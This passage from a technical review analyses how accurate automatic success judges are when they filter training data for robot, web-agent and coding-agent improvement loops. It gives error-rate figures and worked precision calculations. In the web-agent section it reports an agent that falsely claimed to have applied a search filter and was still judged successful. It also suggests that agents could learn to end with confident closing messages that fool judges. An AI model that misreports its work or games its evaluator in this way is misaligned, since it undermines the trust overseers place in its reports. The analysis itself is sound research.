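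The zero rates are probably too optimistic. Gumbsch and colleagues measured the rates on clips cut from three successful demonstrations per task, and counted a clip as a failure if it ended before the robot had finished. The failed clips therefore show unfinished work, but not mistakes such as a nut that fell beside the peg or a can in the wrong bin.

Policies trained with the tuned judges still did better than those trained with the original ones. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the difference was 20 percentage points after about 100 episodes. The reinforcement learning also used human or scripted demonstrations, which made up half of every training batch in one of the two algorithms. Such low recall may have been tolerable because the demonstrations gave the policy a steady supply of real successes.

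Making a judge stricter can also fail to achieve its purpose. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a judge for agents that operate phones and computers. It divides each episode into milestones, checks them and weighs the evidence, and a reviewer looks for overlooked failures. They tested several versions on 1,409 recorded episodes, about half of them successes. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

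| Version | Recall | Precision | FPR | Precision at 10% base success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 88.4% | 85.7% | 14.6% | 40% |
| With a critical reviewer | 82.3% | 92.8% | 6.3% | 59% |
| Every milestone must pass | 5.0% | 89.7% | 0.6% | 49% |

The reviewer more than halved the FPR and lowered recall by six points, which is worthwhile for a weak policy. Requiring every milestone to pass gave by far the lowest FPR, but accepted only about 35 of the 700 successes. Recall fell so far that precision was lower than with the reviewer. Agents often make a mistake and recover from it, so a failed step is poor evidence that the task failed.

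### Three runs of reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues also compared judges with high and low recall. They used reinforcement learning rather than cloning to train a simulated robot, with a learned judge as its only source of reward, while the simulator recorded the true outcomes.

| Run | Recall | FPR | Precision | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall, 500 steps | about 0.98 | rose from 0.08 to about 0.3 | 0.85–0.9, then fell sharply | rose from 55% to 70%, then declined |
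| High recall, 200 steps | about 0.98 | rose to about 0.35 | above about 0.85 | rose steadily |
| Low recall, 200 steps | 0.7–0.8 | 0.1–0.2 | about 0.8 | stayed around 50% |

During the first 300 or so steps of the long run, the FPR almost quadrupled while the policy kept improving. Precision stayed high because failures were becoming rarer. At 55% success, a recall of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.08 give a precision of 94%. At 70% success, the same recall and an FPR of 0.3 still give 88%. After that, the judge accepted so many of the remaining failures that precision dropped, and further training made the policy worse.

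Zhang and colleagues conclude that a very low FPR is neither necessary nor sufficient. The two high-recall runs support "not necessary" well. The evidence for "not sufficient" is less secure, because the low-recall judge didn't have a very low FPR. Its FPR was 0.1 to 0.2, higher than the 0.08 at which the long run began, so this judge started out worse on both measures. It was trained on episodes from only one policy, which succeeded about 45% of the time, while the other judges were also trained on episodes from a policy that succeeded about 70% of the time. It may therefore have been less reliable at recognizing a better policy's successes.

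Low recall probably also does more harm in this kind of reinforcement learning than in cloning. The algorithm subtracts a group's average reward from each episode's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts three episodes out of eight, those three get a weight of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. A real success among the five therefore pushes the policy away from good behavior, whereas in success-filtered cloning it would have zero weight. With a recall of 0.75 and an FPR of 0.15, the ideal cloning model predicts that the success rate will rise from 50% to 83% in one round, but this run showed no gain.

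### When to favor precision and when recall

When the policy is weak, precision should take priority over recall. At a 10% success rate, judge B loses one success for every four failures it removes, and the developers can often replace that success by running more episodes. Once most episodes succeed, the same strictness discards many good examples to remove very few bad ones, so recall should be given more weight.

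This suggests starting with a strict threshold and relaxing it as the policy improves. Each time they relax the threshold, the developers would have to measure the FPR again on the policy's current failures, because these may be harder to detect than the early ones. In Zhang and colleagues' long run, the judge accepted 8% of failures at the start and about 30% when the policy was at its best.

The best level of strictness can depend on how much data is available. A simulator that runs thousands of episodes overnight can make up for a recall of 55% with little more than extra computing time. On a real robot that manages 20 episodes per round, the same recall can leave one or two examples to learn from. A second camera is then likely to help more than a higher threshold, and human demonstrations can keep correct examples in every batch.

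The harm from the judge's errors also depends on whether they are scattered or concentrated in one type of failure. Scattered errors did little harm in the cube experiments, so a developer can tolerate more of them to gain recall. If one failure type accounts for most of the errors, the first thing to check is whether the judge scores those failures clearly lower than successes. If it does, a higher threshold will remove them while discarding few real successes.

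When failures score as high as successes, raising the judge's threshold makes things worse, because it rejects successes while the failures keep passing. Only new evidence, such as an image from a camera that can see a gap under a cube, will remove those failures.

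## Robot improvement loops with automatic success labels

Navasardyan and colleagues point out that developers often put a judge into a robot's training loop without first testing it thoroughly. A real robot also has no simulator to reveal the true outcome, so it is usually hard to tell how many failures the robot in a published loop has imitated. Separate tests of robot success checks give a rough idea.

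### How often robot checks are wrong

Of the 500 cube transfers that passed Bedi's joint-sensor check, 47.6% were failures. In a task that involved inserting a peg into a socket, 31.8% of the 500 episodes that passed a similar check were failures. These shares are not false-positive rates (FPRs), because Bedi kept only the episodes that passed. Contamination would probably be lower if nobody deliberately disturbed the robot's objects.

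A second check could remove much of it. Bedi trained two detectors to find the false successes among the episodes that had passed. One used the speeds of the arm's joints, and the other used the object's position and size in the final image. Applying their error rates to the 500 episodes gives these levels of contamination:

| Task | Robot's own check | With the joint detector | With the image detector |
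|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 47.6% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Peg insertion | 31.8% | 16.9% | 2.8% |

A failed transfer changes the load on the arm, so the joints move differently. When a peg stops beside its socket, the failure is harder to detect from joint motion but clear in an image. The joint detector would do worse on a real robot because it relied on speed differences of about 0.1%, which sensor noise would hide. Both detectors also learned from the simulator's true outcomes, so a developer with a real robot would first have to label some episodes by hand.

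Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, found it hard to check automatically whether a robot had folded a sock in half. A rule based on the sock's shape and area accepted around 20% of failures and rejected around 20% of successes. Their policy folded the sock about 30% of the time, and at that rate about 37% of the episodes the rule accepted for imitation would be failures. A classifier trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labeled attempts still had a validation error of about 15%. One common failure was a sock folded twice into a Z, which is difficult to recognize without depth information.

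The researchers gave up on socks and chose tasks such as hanging a roll of tape on a hook or putting a plastic nut on a peg. For these, a rule could check the color of a few pixels at the hook or peg and confirm that the gripper had opened, with an error rate close to zero. Because researchers prefer tasks whose outcomes they can check, published loops may look better than loops on everyday tasks would.

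Vision-language models can judge a much wider range of tasks, but they are least reliable when success depends on contact. On recordings of assembly work, the best balanced accuracy in Navasardyan and colleagues' main comparison was 0.60. That figure determines the gap between the two acceptance rates:

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 2 \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1$$

At a balanced accuracy of 0.60, a judge that accepts 80% of successes also accepts 60% of failures. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time, 36% of the accepted episodes would be real successes, which is hardly better than the 30% from keeping every episode.

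When the evidence is ambiguous, the judges tend to accept. On 30 staged kitchen failures, Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge overall, accepted 18 in one run and 13 in another. RoboReward-8B, trained specifically to score robot episodes, accepted all 30. Another judge, Gemma-4-31B-it, accepted one of these episodes in which the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. Its written reasoning described the apple as clearly visible in the bowl.

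A few specialized judges have the opposite problem and reject real successes. RoboFAC-7B has a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of the episodes were failures. When Navasardyan and colleagues tested it on 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, it rejected all the failures and 28 of the successes. A filter with these results would have perfect precision but would supply almost no training data.

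Even a simulator's check may not match the task. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which about a quarter of failed episodes involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. In a training loop, such a check could discard episodes in which the robot did what it was told.

### Loops that improved with imperfect judges

In 2024, SOAR, a system for robots that practice on their own, used a vision-language model to filter training data. *VLAW* is a more recent improvement loop on a real robot, and its published results let us separate some of the sources of error.

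The researchers first fine-tuned a pretrained robot model on 25 demonstrations for each of five kinds of task. In each of two rounds, the arm then made 50 real attempts per task, and when the researchers reset the robot, they recorded whether the attempt had succeeded. A baseline policy imitated only the successful real attempts.

The full method added imagined episodes, in which the policy acted in a world model instead of the real scene. A world model is a video generator that predicts what the cameras will see after each action. It produced 500 episodes per task in each round, and an automatic judge chose which ones to imitate along with the real successes.

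| Policy | Stacking | Wiping | Opening a book | Scooping | Drawing | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 62% | 46% | 56% | 44% | 22% | 46.0% |
| Real successes only, round 1 | 80% | 62% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 64.8% |
| Real successes only, round 2 | 88% | 76% | 82% | 74% | 56% | 75.2% |
| With imagined episodes, round 1 | 80% | 72% | 80% | 72% | 68% | 74.4% |
| With imagined episodes, round 2 | 92% | 86% | 86% | 92% | 78% | 86.8% |

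When the researchers asked the judge a plain yes-or-no question about 40 hand-labeled episodes, it accepted 15 of 22 successes and 8 of 18 failures, a false positive rate of 44%. *VLAW* instead uses a threshold of 0.8, which substantially reduced the number of false positives. The researchers also fine-tuned the judge on the real attempts they had labeled.

Imagined episodes can contain false successes that even a perfect judge of the video would accept. If the world model wrongly predicts that a grasp will hold, the video shows a success, though the same actions would fail on the real robot. *VLAW* tested for this by replaying recorded actions in the world model. After training on expert demonstrations alone, the world model predicted success in 11 of 20 clips that had actually ended in failure. After it had also trained on the robot's own attempts, which included many failures, that number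 fell to 1 of 20.

Adding the imagined episodes raised the final success rate by 11.6 points, so the extra data helped more than any remaining false successes hurt. The size of that harm is still unknown, because the two policies differ in both the amount of data and the source of the labels. Measuring it would require a third policy trained on imagined episodes with correct labels, and getting those labels would mean carrying out the same actions on the real arm.

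The baseline also improved much more slowly than the ideal model predicts. In that model, the odds of success multiply by 4.75 per round even with the lenient judge A. With correct labels, the baseline's odds multiplied by about 2.2 in the first round and 1.6 in the second. Improvement was probably limited by how much a policy could learn from roughly 10 to 40 successes per task in each round, rather than by label quality.

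*Self-Improving Loops for Visual Robotic Planning* (2025) tested the judge's effect more directly by changing only the judge in a system that trains a video model to plan a robot's movements. The system improved over successive rounds with either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and Gemini gave the best result among the vision-language judges. When the system trained on every episode without filtering out failures, its gains were marginal in one setting, but it kept improving in another that used a Panda arm and a model that also drew on internet video.

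What the system learns helps explain the second result. A video of a failed grasp still shows how the arm and objects move, so it can improve a model that predicts video. A policy that directly imitates actions has less to gain from the same episode because it also learns to repeat the failed grasp.

*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested different rates of success-detection errors, though without any training. In the systems it tested, a vision-language model gives a robot policy one command at a time, and a success detector determines when to move on to the next. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At higher rates, false positives sharply reduced performance, probably because the system moved on before the robot had finished. False negatives did less damage, since the detector usually caught a missed success at a later check.

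This resembles the advantage of a low FPR in cloning, but a false positive here ruins the current episode, while in a training loop it affects later policies. The researchers also made the errors independent from one moment to the next. They caution that a real detector may keep missing the same success, in which case the command might not end for a long time.

### Correct labels and little progress

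Some loops stop improving even when their success labels are correct. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2026) compared filtered cloning with a form of reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks, collecting 200 episodes per round for 10 to 20 rounds. Filtered cloning improved at first but soon leveled off on most tasks, and larger batches made little difference.

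The researchers also tested a real robot arm on hanging a roll of tape on a hook. After three rounds of 30 episodes, filtered cloning had not improved on the starting policy. A pixel-color check at the hook labeled the episodes, and the researchers verified that its error rate was close to zero, so false successes can't explain the result.

The reinforcement learning method did keep improving. It used both failures and successes to estimate each action's value, and the robot then took the most promising of several actions its policy proposed. Its successful episodes also covered a wider range of movements. Dong and colleagues suggest that the cloned policy had already learned what it could from its demonstrations, so its own successes added little. The lucky cube is the extreme case, because success there depends only on chance and imitating successes changes nothing.

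Mirchandani and colleagues had earlier found similar limits on seven tasks, five simulated and two real. In each round, they mixed the policy's latest successful episodes equally with the original human demonstrations and trained a new policy from scratch. These are the success rates for the tasks they ran over several rounds:

| Task | Demonstrations | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
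|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can in a basket | 2 | 16.5% | 45.5% | 60% | 78% | |
| Soup can in a basket | 5 | 54.5% | 84% | 82.5% | 82% | |
| Book in a caddy | 2 | 40.5% | 40% | 37.5% | 44% | |
| Book in a caddy | 5 | 51.5% | 64% | 74.3% | 72% | |
| Square nut on a peg | 10 | 15.5% | 17% | 13% | 21% | 18.5% |
| Square nut on a peg | 50 | 44.5% | 38.5% | 36% | 35% | 35% |
| Tape on a hook (real) | 20 | 44% | 55% | 50% | | |
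| Plastic nut on a peg (real) | 50 | 47% | 57% | 46% | | |

Each simulated figure comes from 200 attempts and each real one from 100, so chance could explain changes of several points. Only the soup task with two demonstrations shows large gains in every round. The square-nut policy that started with 50 demonstrations seems to have gotten worse.

Its results by stage help explain why. After one round, the robot moved the nut in 99.5% of attempts, up from 67.5%. But only 39% of those attempts ended with the nut on the peg, down from 66%. Mirchandani and colleagues suspect that small variations in the movements matter most at this tight fit. An episode can succeed with a movement that would usually fail, and imitating that movement can make the policy less reliable even if every success label is correct.

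A policy's own successes also come mostly from situations it can already handle. On the tape task, adding 320 of these successes to 20 demonstrations raised the success rate from 44% to no more than 48%. Adding 30 human demonstrations instead raised it to 80%. Demonstrations helped most when they began from positions where the robot had failed, which success filtering tends to leave out.

In other experiments, there may be too little added data to have a visible effect. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated arm to move a chess king from one named square to another. A policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded about 32% of the time. They had it make 1,000 more attempts, used the simulator to identify the successes, and trained a new policy on these together with the demonstrations. The new policy succeeded in 32.9% of attempts,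 compared with 29.9% for a policy trained equally long on the demonstrations alone. With longer training, the figures were 34% and 32%.

Kripner and Straka count this as a negative result, because each figure has a margin of error of about three points and they trained each policy only once. But a large gain was unlikely, because the filter added only about 320 episodes. In their other results, going from 1,000 to 3,200 demonstrations raised success by 8 points. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, 320 extra demonstrations would add about 2 points. The robot's own successes may therefore have been about as useful as demonstrations, even though the test showed no clear improvement.

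Sometimes the robot's environment changes between rounds. When Mirchandani and colleagues had one fixed policy hang an oven mitt several hundred times in a day, its success rate fell steadily. The rate recovered after the mitt had lain still for several hours, probably because repeated handling had slightly deformed the fabric. In a training loop, the same decline could be mistaken for the effect of bad training data.

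The training schedule can produce a misleading gain in the same way. The learning rate controls the size of each training update. With 10,000 demonstrations, Kripner and Straka's policy had a success rate of 48.9% when the learning rate was constant and 60.2% when they reduced it to zero over the last tenth of training. A developer who reduced the learning rate only in the second round could see an 11-point gain unrelated to the new episodes. Longer training can have a similar effect, and it raised the same policy's success rate from 60.2% to 64.1% without new data.

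To show that false successes caused a stall, researchers would have to run the same loop with correct labels and find that it improves further. They can attribute a gain to the judged episodes only if the policy beats one trained just as long on the old data. On a real robot, the policies being compared should be tested in the same period, in case the objects or the lighting change.

### When the judge also measures progress

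A judge that filters the training data can also count the successes, which makes it tempting to use its acceptance rate as the result of the experiment. This apparent success rate, $a$, mixes real successes with false ones:

$$a = s \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-s) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

Judge A has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.20, so a policy that succeeds 20% of the time appears to succeed 35% of the time. If the policy improves to 80%, its apparent success rate is also 80%. The measured gain is 45 points instead of 60 because the starting rate was overstated. As long as the error rates stay fixed, the apparent gain is the true gain multiplied by TPR − FPR.

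A policy's apparent success rate can rise without any real improvement if the judge's error rates change. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 50%, but its failures become harder to recognize and judge A's FPR rises from 0.20 to 0.60. The apparent success rate then climbs from 57.5% to 77.5%.

Solving the formula for $s$ gives a correction:

$$s = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

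If judge A accepts 70% of episodes, the corrected estimate of the success rate is about 67%. But if its false positive rate has risen unnoticed to 0.50, the true rate is only 44%. The correction therefore needs error rates measured on the current policy. Guan and colleagues recommend testing a monitor on the failures a policy still makes and reporting how often they occur.

Developers can find the true success rate without estimating the judge's error rates by hand-checking random samples of both accepted and rejected episodes. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of a batch, and the samples show that 90% of the accepted episodes and 10% of the rejected ones are real successes. The true success rate is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The 90% figure is also the precision of the training data.

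In one loop, people measured success independently of the judge. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FIND, a system in which a real robot arm practices eight tasks, such as opening a drawer and hanging up a mug. FIND uses reinforcement learning, not behavior cloning, to train a small policy that corrects the actions of a larger, fixed pretrained policy. After each episode, a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compares images from before and after and labels the episode a success or failure, and this label is the reward.

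Over five training runs, the average success rate in the human-assessed tests rose from 55% to 71.9%. The judge's figure, based on recent practice episodes, ended at 70.4%, so reporting only that figure would have made little difference here.

In a separate test, the judge gave the right verdict on all 100 pairs of images, and the formula predicts a small difference when a judge is this accurate. Even if only half of those pairs showed failures, the result would rule out an FPR above about 6% with 95% confidence. At a success rate of 71.9%, an FPR of 6% would add less than two points to the apparent rate. The agreement between the two figures doesn't show that every verdict during training was right, because they come from different episodes and false successes can offset missed ones.

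FIND also uses the verdicts to decide what to practice. It estimates each task's success rate from the last 20 verdicts, and gives the task a weight of one minus that rate, with a small minimum. The higher the weight, the more often the robot practices the task. With perfect recall and ignoring the minimum, the formula gives

$$1-a = (1-s)(1-\text{FPR})$$

If the robot opens a drawer in 40% of attempts and the judge labels half of its failures as successes, its measured success rate is 70%. The task's practice weight is then 0.3 instead of 0.6, so the robot practices less on a task whose failures the judge tends to miss.

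## Web and phone agents trained on judged successes

A web agent clicks and types in a browser to carry out a request, and a phone agent does the same on a touchscreen. Developers train both in the same loop as robots, with a language model as the judge. These agents are useful for research because software can often check the true outcome. The benchmark WebArena, for example, runs copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, and includes a check for each task. The check may compare the agent's answer with a stored one or inspect the final page. Researchers can hide this check during training, use it afterwards to count the false successes, and rerun the experiment with the check as the judge.

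### How reliable the judges and checks are

Lù and colleagues tested 12 language-model judges on 1,302 episodes labeled by six experts, drawn from four agents and five benchmarks. When two experts labeled the same episode, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The researchers ranked the judges by precision because it matters most for fine-tuning. The last column below is an estimate based on the 27% of all episodes that the experts labeled as successes.

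| Judge | Precision | Recall | Estimated FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 20% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 28% |
| The benchmarks' own checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% |

GPT-4o has a lower estimated false positive rate than the lenient judge A, but 30% of the episodes it accepts are still failures because most attempts fail. Its precision ranged from 63% on VisualWebArena, whose tasks require understanding images, to 95% on a benchmark of basic office tasks.

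The written checks accept few failures but miss 44% of the real successes. For example, when a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, an agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park. The check rejected the answer because it required the park's name and nothing else. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent's success rate was 42.3% according to the experts but 25.6% according to the checks.

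The judges tend to err by accepting the agent's own account of what it did. In one case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, wrote that it had applied it, and was judged successful. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found the same weakness on two other benchmarks, where judges treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished. An agent that imitates such episodes could learn to end every attempt with a confident message, and the same judge would then miss more of its failures.

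### Eight disputed labels out of thirty

The experts' labels can be wrong too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had another expert review 30 episodes that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labeled as successes. In all 30, the agent had stopped on its own before the step limit. The reviewer judged 8 of the episodes to be failures.

The paper calls this an FPR of about 0.27, but the annotators had accepted all 30 episodes, so the figure is one minus precision. To estimate the FPR, we also need the rejected episodes. The full collection has 312 successes and 283 failures in which the agent stopped on its own. If 8 in 30 of those successes were really failures, about 83 episodes would be mislabeled. Assuming the failure labels were all correct, the annotators' FPR would be 83/(83 + 283), or about 23%.

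With only 30 episodes, the 95% interval for the share of false successes runs from 12% to 46%. Some of the disagreement is also about how strictly to read a task. In one disputed episode, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

Rosset and colleagues found other signs that people accept near misses. They had annotators label 106 episodes, then showed them the verdict and reasoning of an automatic judge called the Universal Verifier. The annotators changed 34 of their outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had at first credited an agent that found a list of neighborhood maps but never gave it to the user. The annotators may have deferred to the judge, so these changes don't prove that the first labels were wrong.

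The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria for each task and checks each one against the most relevant screenshots. Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier judges on a separate set of 140 episodes. The last column is calculated for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time.

| Judge | Underlying model | Recall | FPR | Precision at 20% base success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 76% | 45% | 30% |
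| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 56% | 10% | 58% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 67% | 22% | 43% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 43% | 7% | 61% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 1% | 94% |

Giving the earlier judges a stronger model sharply lowered their FPRs but also made them miss many more successes. The Universal Verifier's 94% may not hold elsewhere. On the 106 episodes, its FPR was 8% and its recall 69%, which would give a precision of 68% at the same base rate. Those figures use labels that annotators gave after seeing its verdicts. Against the annotators' original labels, its recall was only 38%.

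### SOLO: learning from one attempt per task

*One Rollout Is All You Get* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that false successes can be nearly harmless. Its method, SOLO, trains an agent while it works for a user. The agent gets a single attempt at each task, because it can't take back an email or a purchase, and nobody tells it whether it succeeded.

After each attempt, a judge reads the instruction, the screenshots and the actions. If the judge accepts the attempt, it enters a window that holds the four most recent training examples. Otherwise, another model looks for a smaller task that the first part of the attempt completed. For instance, an agent that failed to buy a product may still have found it. A further check compares the claim that the smaller task was completed with a screenshot. If the claim passes, that part of the attempt enters the window with the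 smaller task as its instruction.

Each new example triggers one training step on all the examples in the window, if at least one of them is an episode the judge accepted. The step changes only an adapter, a small add-on about 0.2% of the model's size.

Wang and colleagues tested SOLO on 108 WebArena tasks and 137 VisualWebArena tasks. The agent went through each set three times, and the researchers reset the websites between rounds. They used the benchmark's own check to score every attempt and to measure the judge's precision. These are the results for the agent Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over three runs:

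| Judge | VisualWebArena: precision | VisualWebArena: agent success | WebArena: precision | WebArena: agent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 14.8% | | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.35 | 17.3% | 0.54 | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.43 | 19.1% | 0.46 | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 20.9% | 0.66 | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 18.9% | 0.76 | 23.0% |
| Benchmark's check | 1.00 | 20.5% | 1.00 | 23.4% |

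Agents trained on any judge's labels did better than the untrained agent, but a more precise judge didn't reliably lead to more success. GPT-5 was the most precise of the four models on both benchmarks, but the agent did better when GPT-5 mini was the judge. The clearest sign of harm from false success labels is on VisualWebArena, where the least precise judge produced the weakest trained agent.

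Even that result reflects more than the choice of judge, because each model in the table also relabeled failed attempts. Agent success on VisualWebArena fell from 20.9% to 18.2% when Qwen3-VL-8B replaced GPT-5 mini only as the judge, and to 17.4% when it replaced GPT-5 mini only for relabeling.

The last row is a cleaner test because only the judge changed, to a perfect one, while GPT-5 mini still did the relabeling. About half of GPT-5 mini's acceptances (49%) were false on VisualWebArena and 34% were false on WebArena, but removing all the false ones produced no improvement. With three runs per condition, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the perfect judge is −5 to +4.5 points on VisualWebArena and −4 to +1 on WebArena. A useful gain therefore remains possible on VisualWebArena, but a gain of more than about one point is unlikely on WebArena.

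The perfect judge always agrees with the benchmark's check, but that check can be wrong. On WebArena, GPT-5 mini accepted about 25 episodes per run that the check rejected. If the check missed as many successes here as it did in Lù and colleagues' data, it would have rejected about 50 real successes per run. Some of the 25 "false" successes may therefore have been good examples, in which case removing them would bring little benefit. The re-audit suggests that the experts' labels were too generous, which would mean the check missed fewer successes than this estimate assumes.

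### What SOLO learns from an accepted episode

SOLO differs from success-filtered behavior cloning in a way that could explain this result. Ordinary cloning raises the probability of the action the agent took. SOLO instead trains the model toward its own four most likely predictions for each token, the small unit of text in which the model writes its reasoning and actions. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$, the target for each of the top four is

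$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in \text{top } 4} p(u)}$$

All other tokens get a target of zero. Suppose the model gives its top four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 5%, and the agent takes the second one, which is a mistake. If the judge accepts the episode, cloning pushes the probability of that mistake from 30% toward 100%. SOLO's target for that option is 0.30/0.95, or 31.6%. The target would be the same if the agent had taken the first option.

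A run judged successful therefore does little to reinforce the particular actions in it, whether right or wrong. The judge's verdict still determines which situations the model trains on, but it affects training much less than it does in cloning.

The model still needs some guidance about what to train on. Wang and colleagues trained it to be more confident in its own predictions on every episode, with no judge and no relabeling. Results on WebArena didn't improve, and on VisualWebArena successes per run fell from an average of 61 to between 23 and 36. This variant also used a different loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the judge. Training SOLO on randomly chosen episodes would be a better test.

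The relabeled attempts also dilute the judge's errors. On WebArena, the judge accepted an average of 74 episodes per run, 25 of them false, and relabeling added 134 partial episodes. This reduced false successes to about 12% of the training examples, although some of the relabeled episodes may also have been wrong. On VisualWebArena, false successes made up about 32%. Without relabeling, SOLO kept only about a third of its gain.

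Relabeling also complicates the comparison with the perfect judge. When that judge rejects a false success, the first part of the episode can still enter the training data, relabeled as a smaller task. The comparison therefore shows the effect of relabeling such episodes where possible, rather than simply discarding them.

SOLO's updates are also few and conservative. The agent trained for fewer than 200 steps per run, and each example was used in at most four of them. The errors may also have been varied enough to do little harm, since evenly spread errors mostly slow learning down.

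### Imitating the actions instead

Wang and colleagues also tested a version of SOLO that imitates the tokens the agent actually produced. It kept the window, the relabeling and GPT-5 mini as the judge, which makes it much closer to behavior cloning. On WebArena, the results changed sharply from round to round:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no training | 18.8% | 20.1% | 21.3% |
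| Success, SOLO | 24.1% | 24.7% | 25.9% |
| Success, imitating actions | 19.8% | 26.9% | 19.4% |
| Out of steps, no training | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Out of steps, SOLO | 7% | 12% | 19% |
| Out of steps, imitating actions | 8% | 36% | 74% |

In the second round, the imitating agent did slightly better than SOLO. By the third, about three quarters of its episodes ran until the 30-step limit, and its success rate had fallen back to about that of the untrained agent.

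On VisualWebArena, the share of episodes that ran out of steps also rose, to 42%, but the imitating agent succeeded almost as often as SOLO over all three rounds (20.6% versus 20.9%).

Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent came to follow its recorded sequences too closely. The gradients were also about 30 times larger than SOLO's at the same learning rate. The updates themselves probably differed by less, because the optimizer, AdamW, adjusts for the typical size of the gradients.

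Another possible cause is the judge's instruction to accept an episode if the agent completed the task partway through, even if the agent then kept going. Such an episode is a real success, but imitating it teaches the agent to continue after it has finished. Even a judge with perfect precision could therefore supply data that makes episodes longer.

It isn't clear how much of the decline came from false successes, because Wang and colleagues don't report a run of behavior cloning with a perfect judge. Their perfect-judge result shows that SOLO tolerates false successes, but it doesn't show whether behavior cloning would.

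### Filtering single steps

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used behavior cloning on the agent's own actions, but their judge scored each step instead of the whole episode. They trained one version of the agent only on the steps the judge considered progress toward the goal and, for comparison, another on all the steps.

| Training data | iOS: tasks solved out of 52 | Android: tasks solved out of 96 |
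|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 15 |
| All steps | 11 | 18.9 |
| Accepted steps only | 14 | 26.0 |

People agreed with the judge on 43 of 50 steps sampled from the iOS experiment, so the judge seems to have helped despite a noticeable error rate. The difference of three iOS tasks could be due to chance, but the larger Android gain is an average over three training runs. Training without any filter produced between a third and a half of the total improvement. Pan and colleagues didn't test a perfect judge, so it is unknown how much the judge's errors reduced the improvement.

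Human demonstrations can fail too. Pan and colleagues examined demonstrations from a large Android dataset and found that about 36% failed, often because the person stopped too early or did the wrong task.

Filtering individual steps can limit the harm from a false success. In the cereal episode, for example, a judge could keep the search for the right box and reject the decision to stop before buying it. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies this idea to coding agents, using a second model to mark which steps are worth training on. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) removes incorrect steps from both successful and failed episodes of agents that operate graphical interfaces.

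### Coding agents with strict and lenient filters

Experiments that vary the strictness of the filter are easier to find for coding agents, and their results conflict. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model change some code and then try to reproduce the change from a written description. They scored each second attempt by the share of the original changed lines it contained. They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on sets of attempts with different minimum scores, from no minimum to a perfect match.

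With up to 7,400 training episodes, the stricter filters did not clearly improve results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The differences between filters were at most 2.9 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Shen and colleagues suggest that a model can learn how to turn a request into a code change even from an incorrect attempt. Their score is also an imperfect measure of correctness, because a different change may be equally good.

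*daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports the opposite. It compares GLM-4.6 fine-tuned on filtered and unfiltered episodes, using 1,181 queries in each case. The average score over five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.421 after training on filtered episodes and 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench, the filtered version scored 0.618 and the unfiltered one 0.090. The unfiltered version scored zero on a tool-use benchmark, so the bad episodes may have damaged something basic, such as how the model calls its tools.

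One likely reason for the disagreement is that the episodes came from different sources. Qwen3-32B solved 24.4% of the SWE-bench problems before training, and its teacher solved 50.5%, so even the teacher's failed attempts may have contained better work than the student's own. The *daVinci-Agency* experiment used a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. A model learns less from its own failures than from a stronger teacher's, and the *daVinci-Agency* result is more relevant to a self-training loop because the model there also learns from its own output.

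*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 16 ways of selecting episodes for a coding agent, using sets of 500 to 2,000, and concluded that the number of episodes mattered more than their quality.

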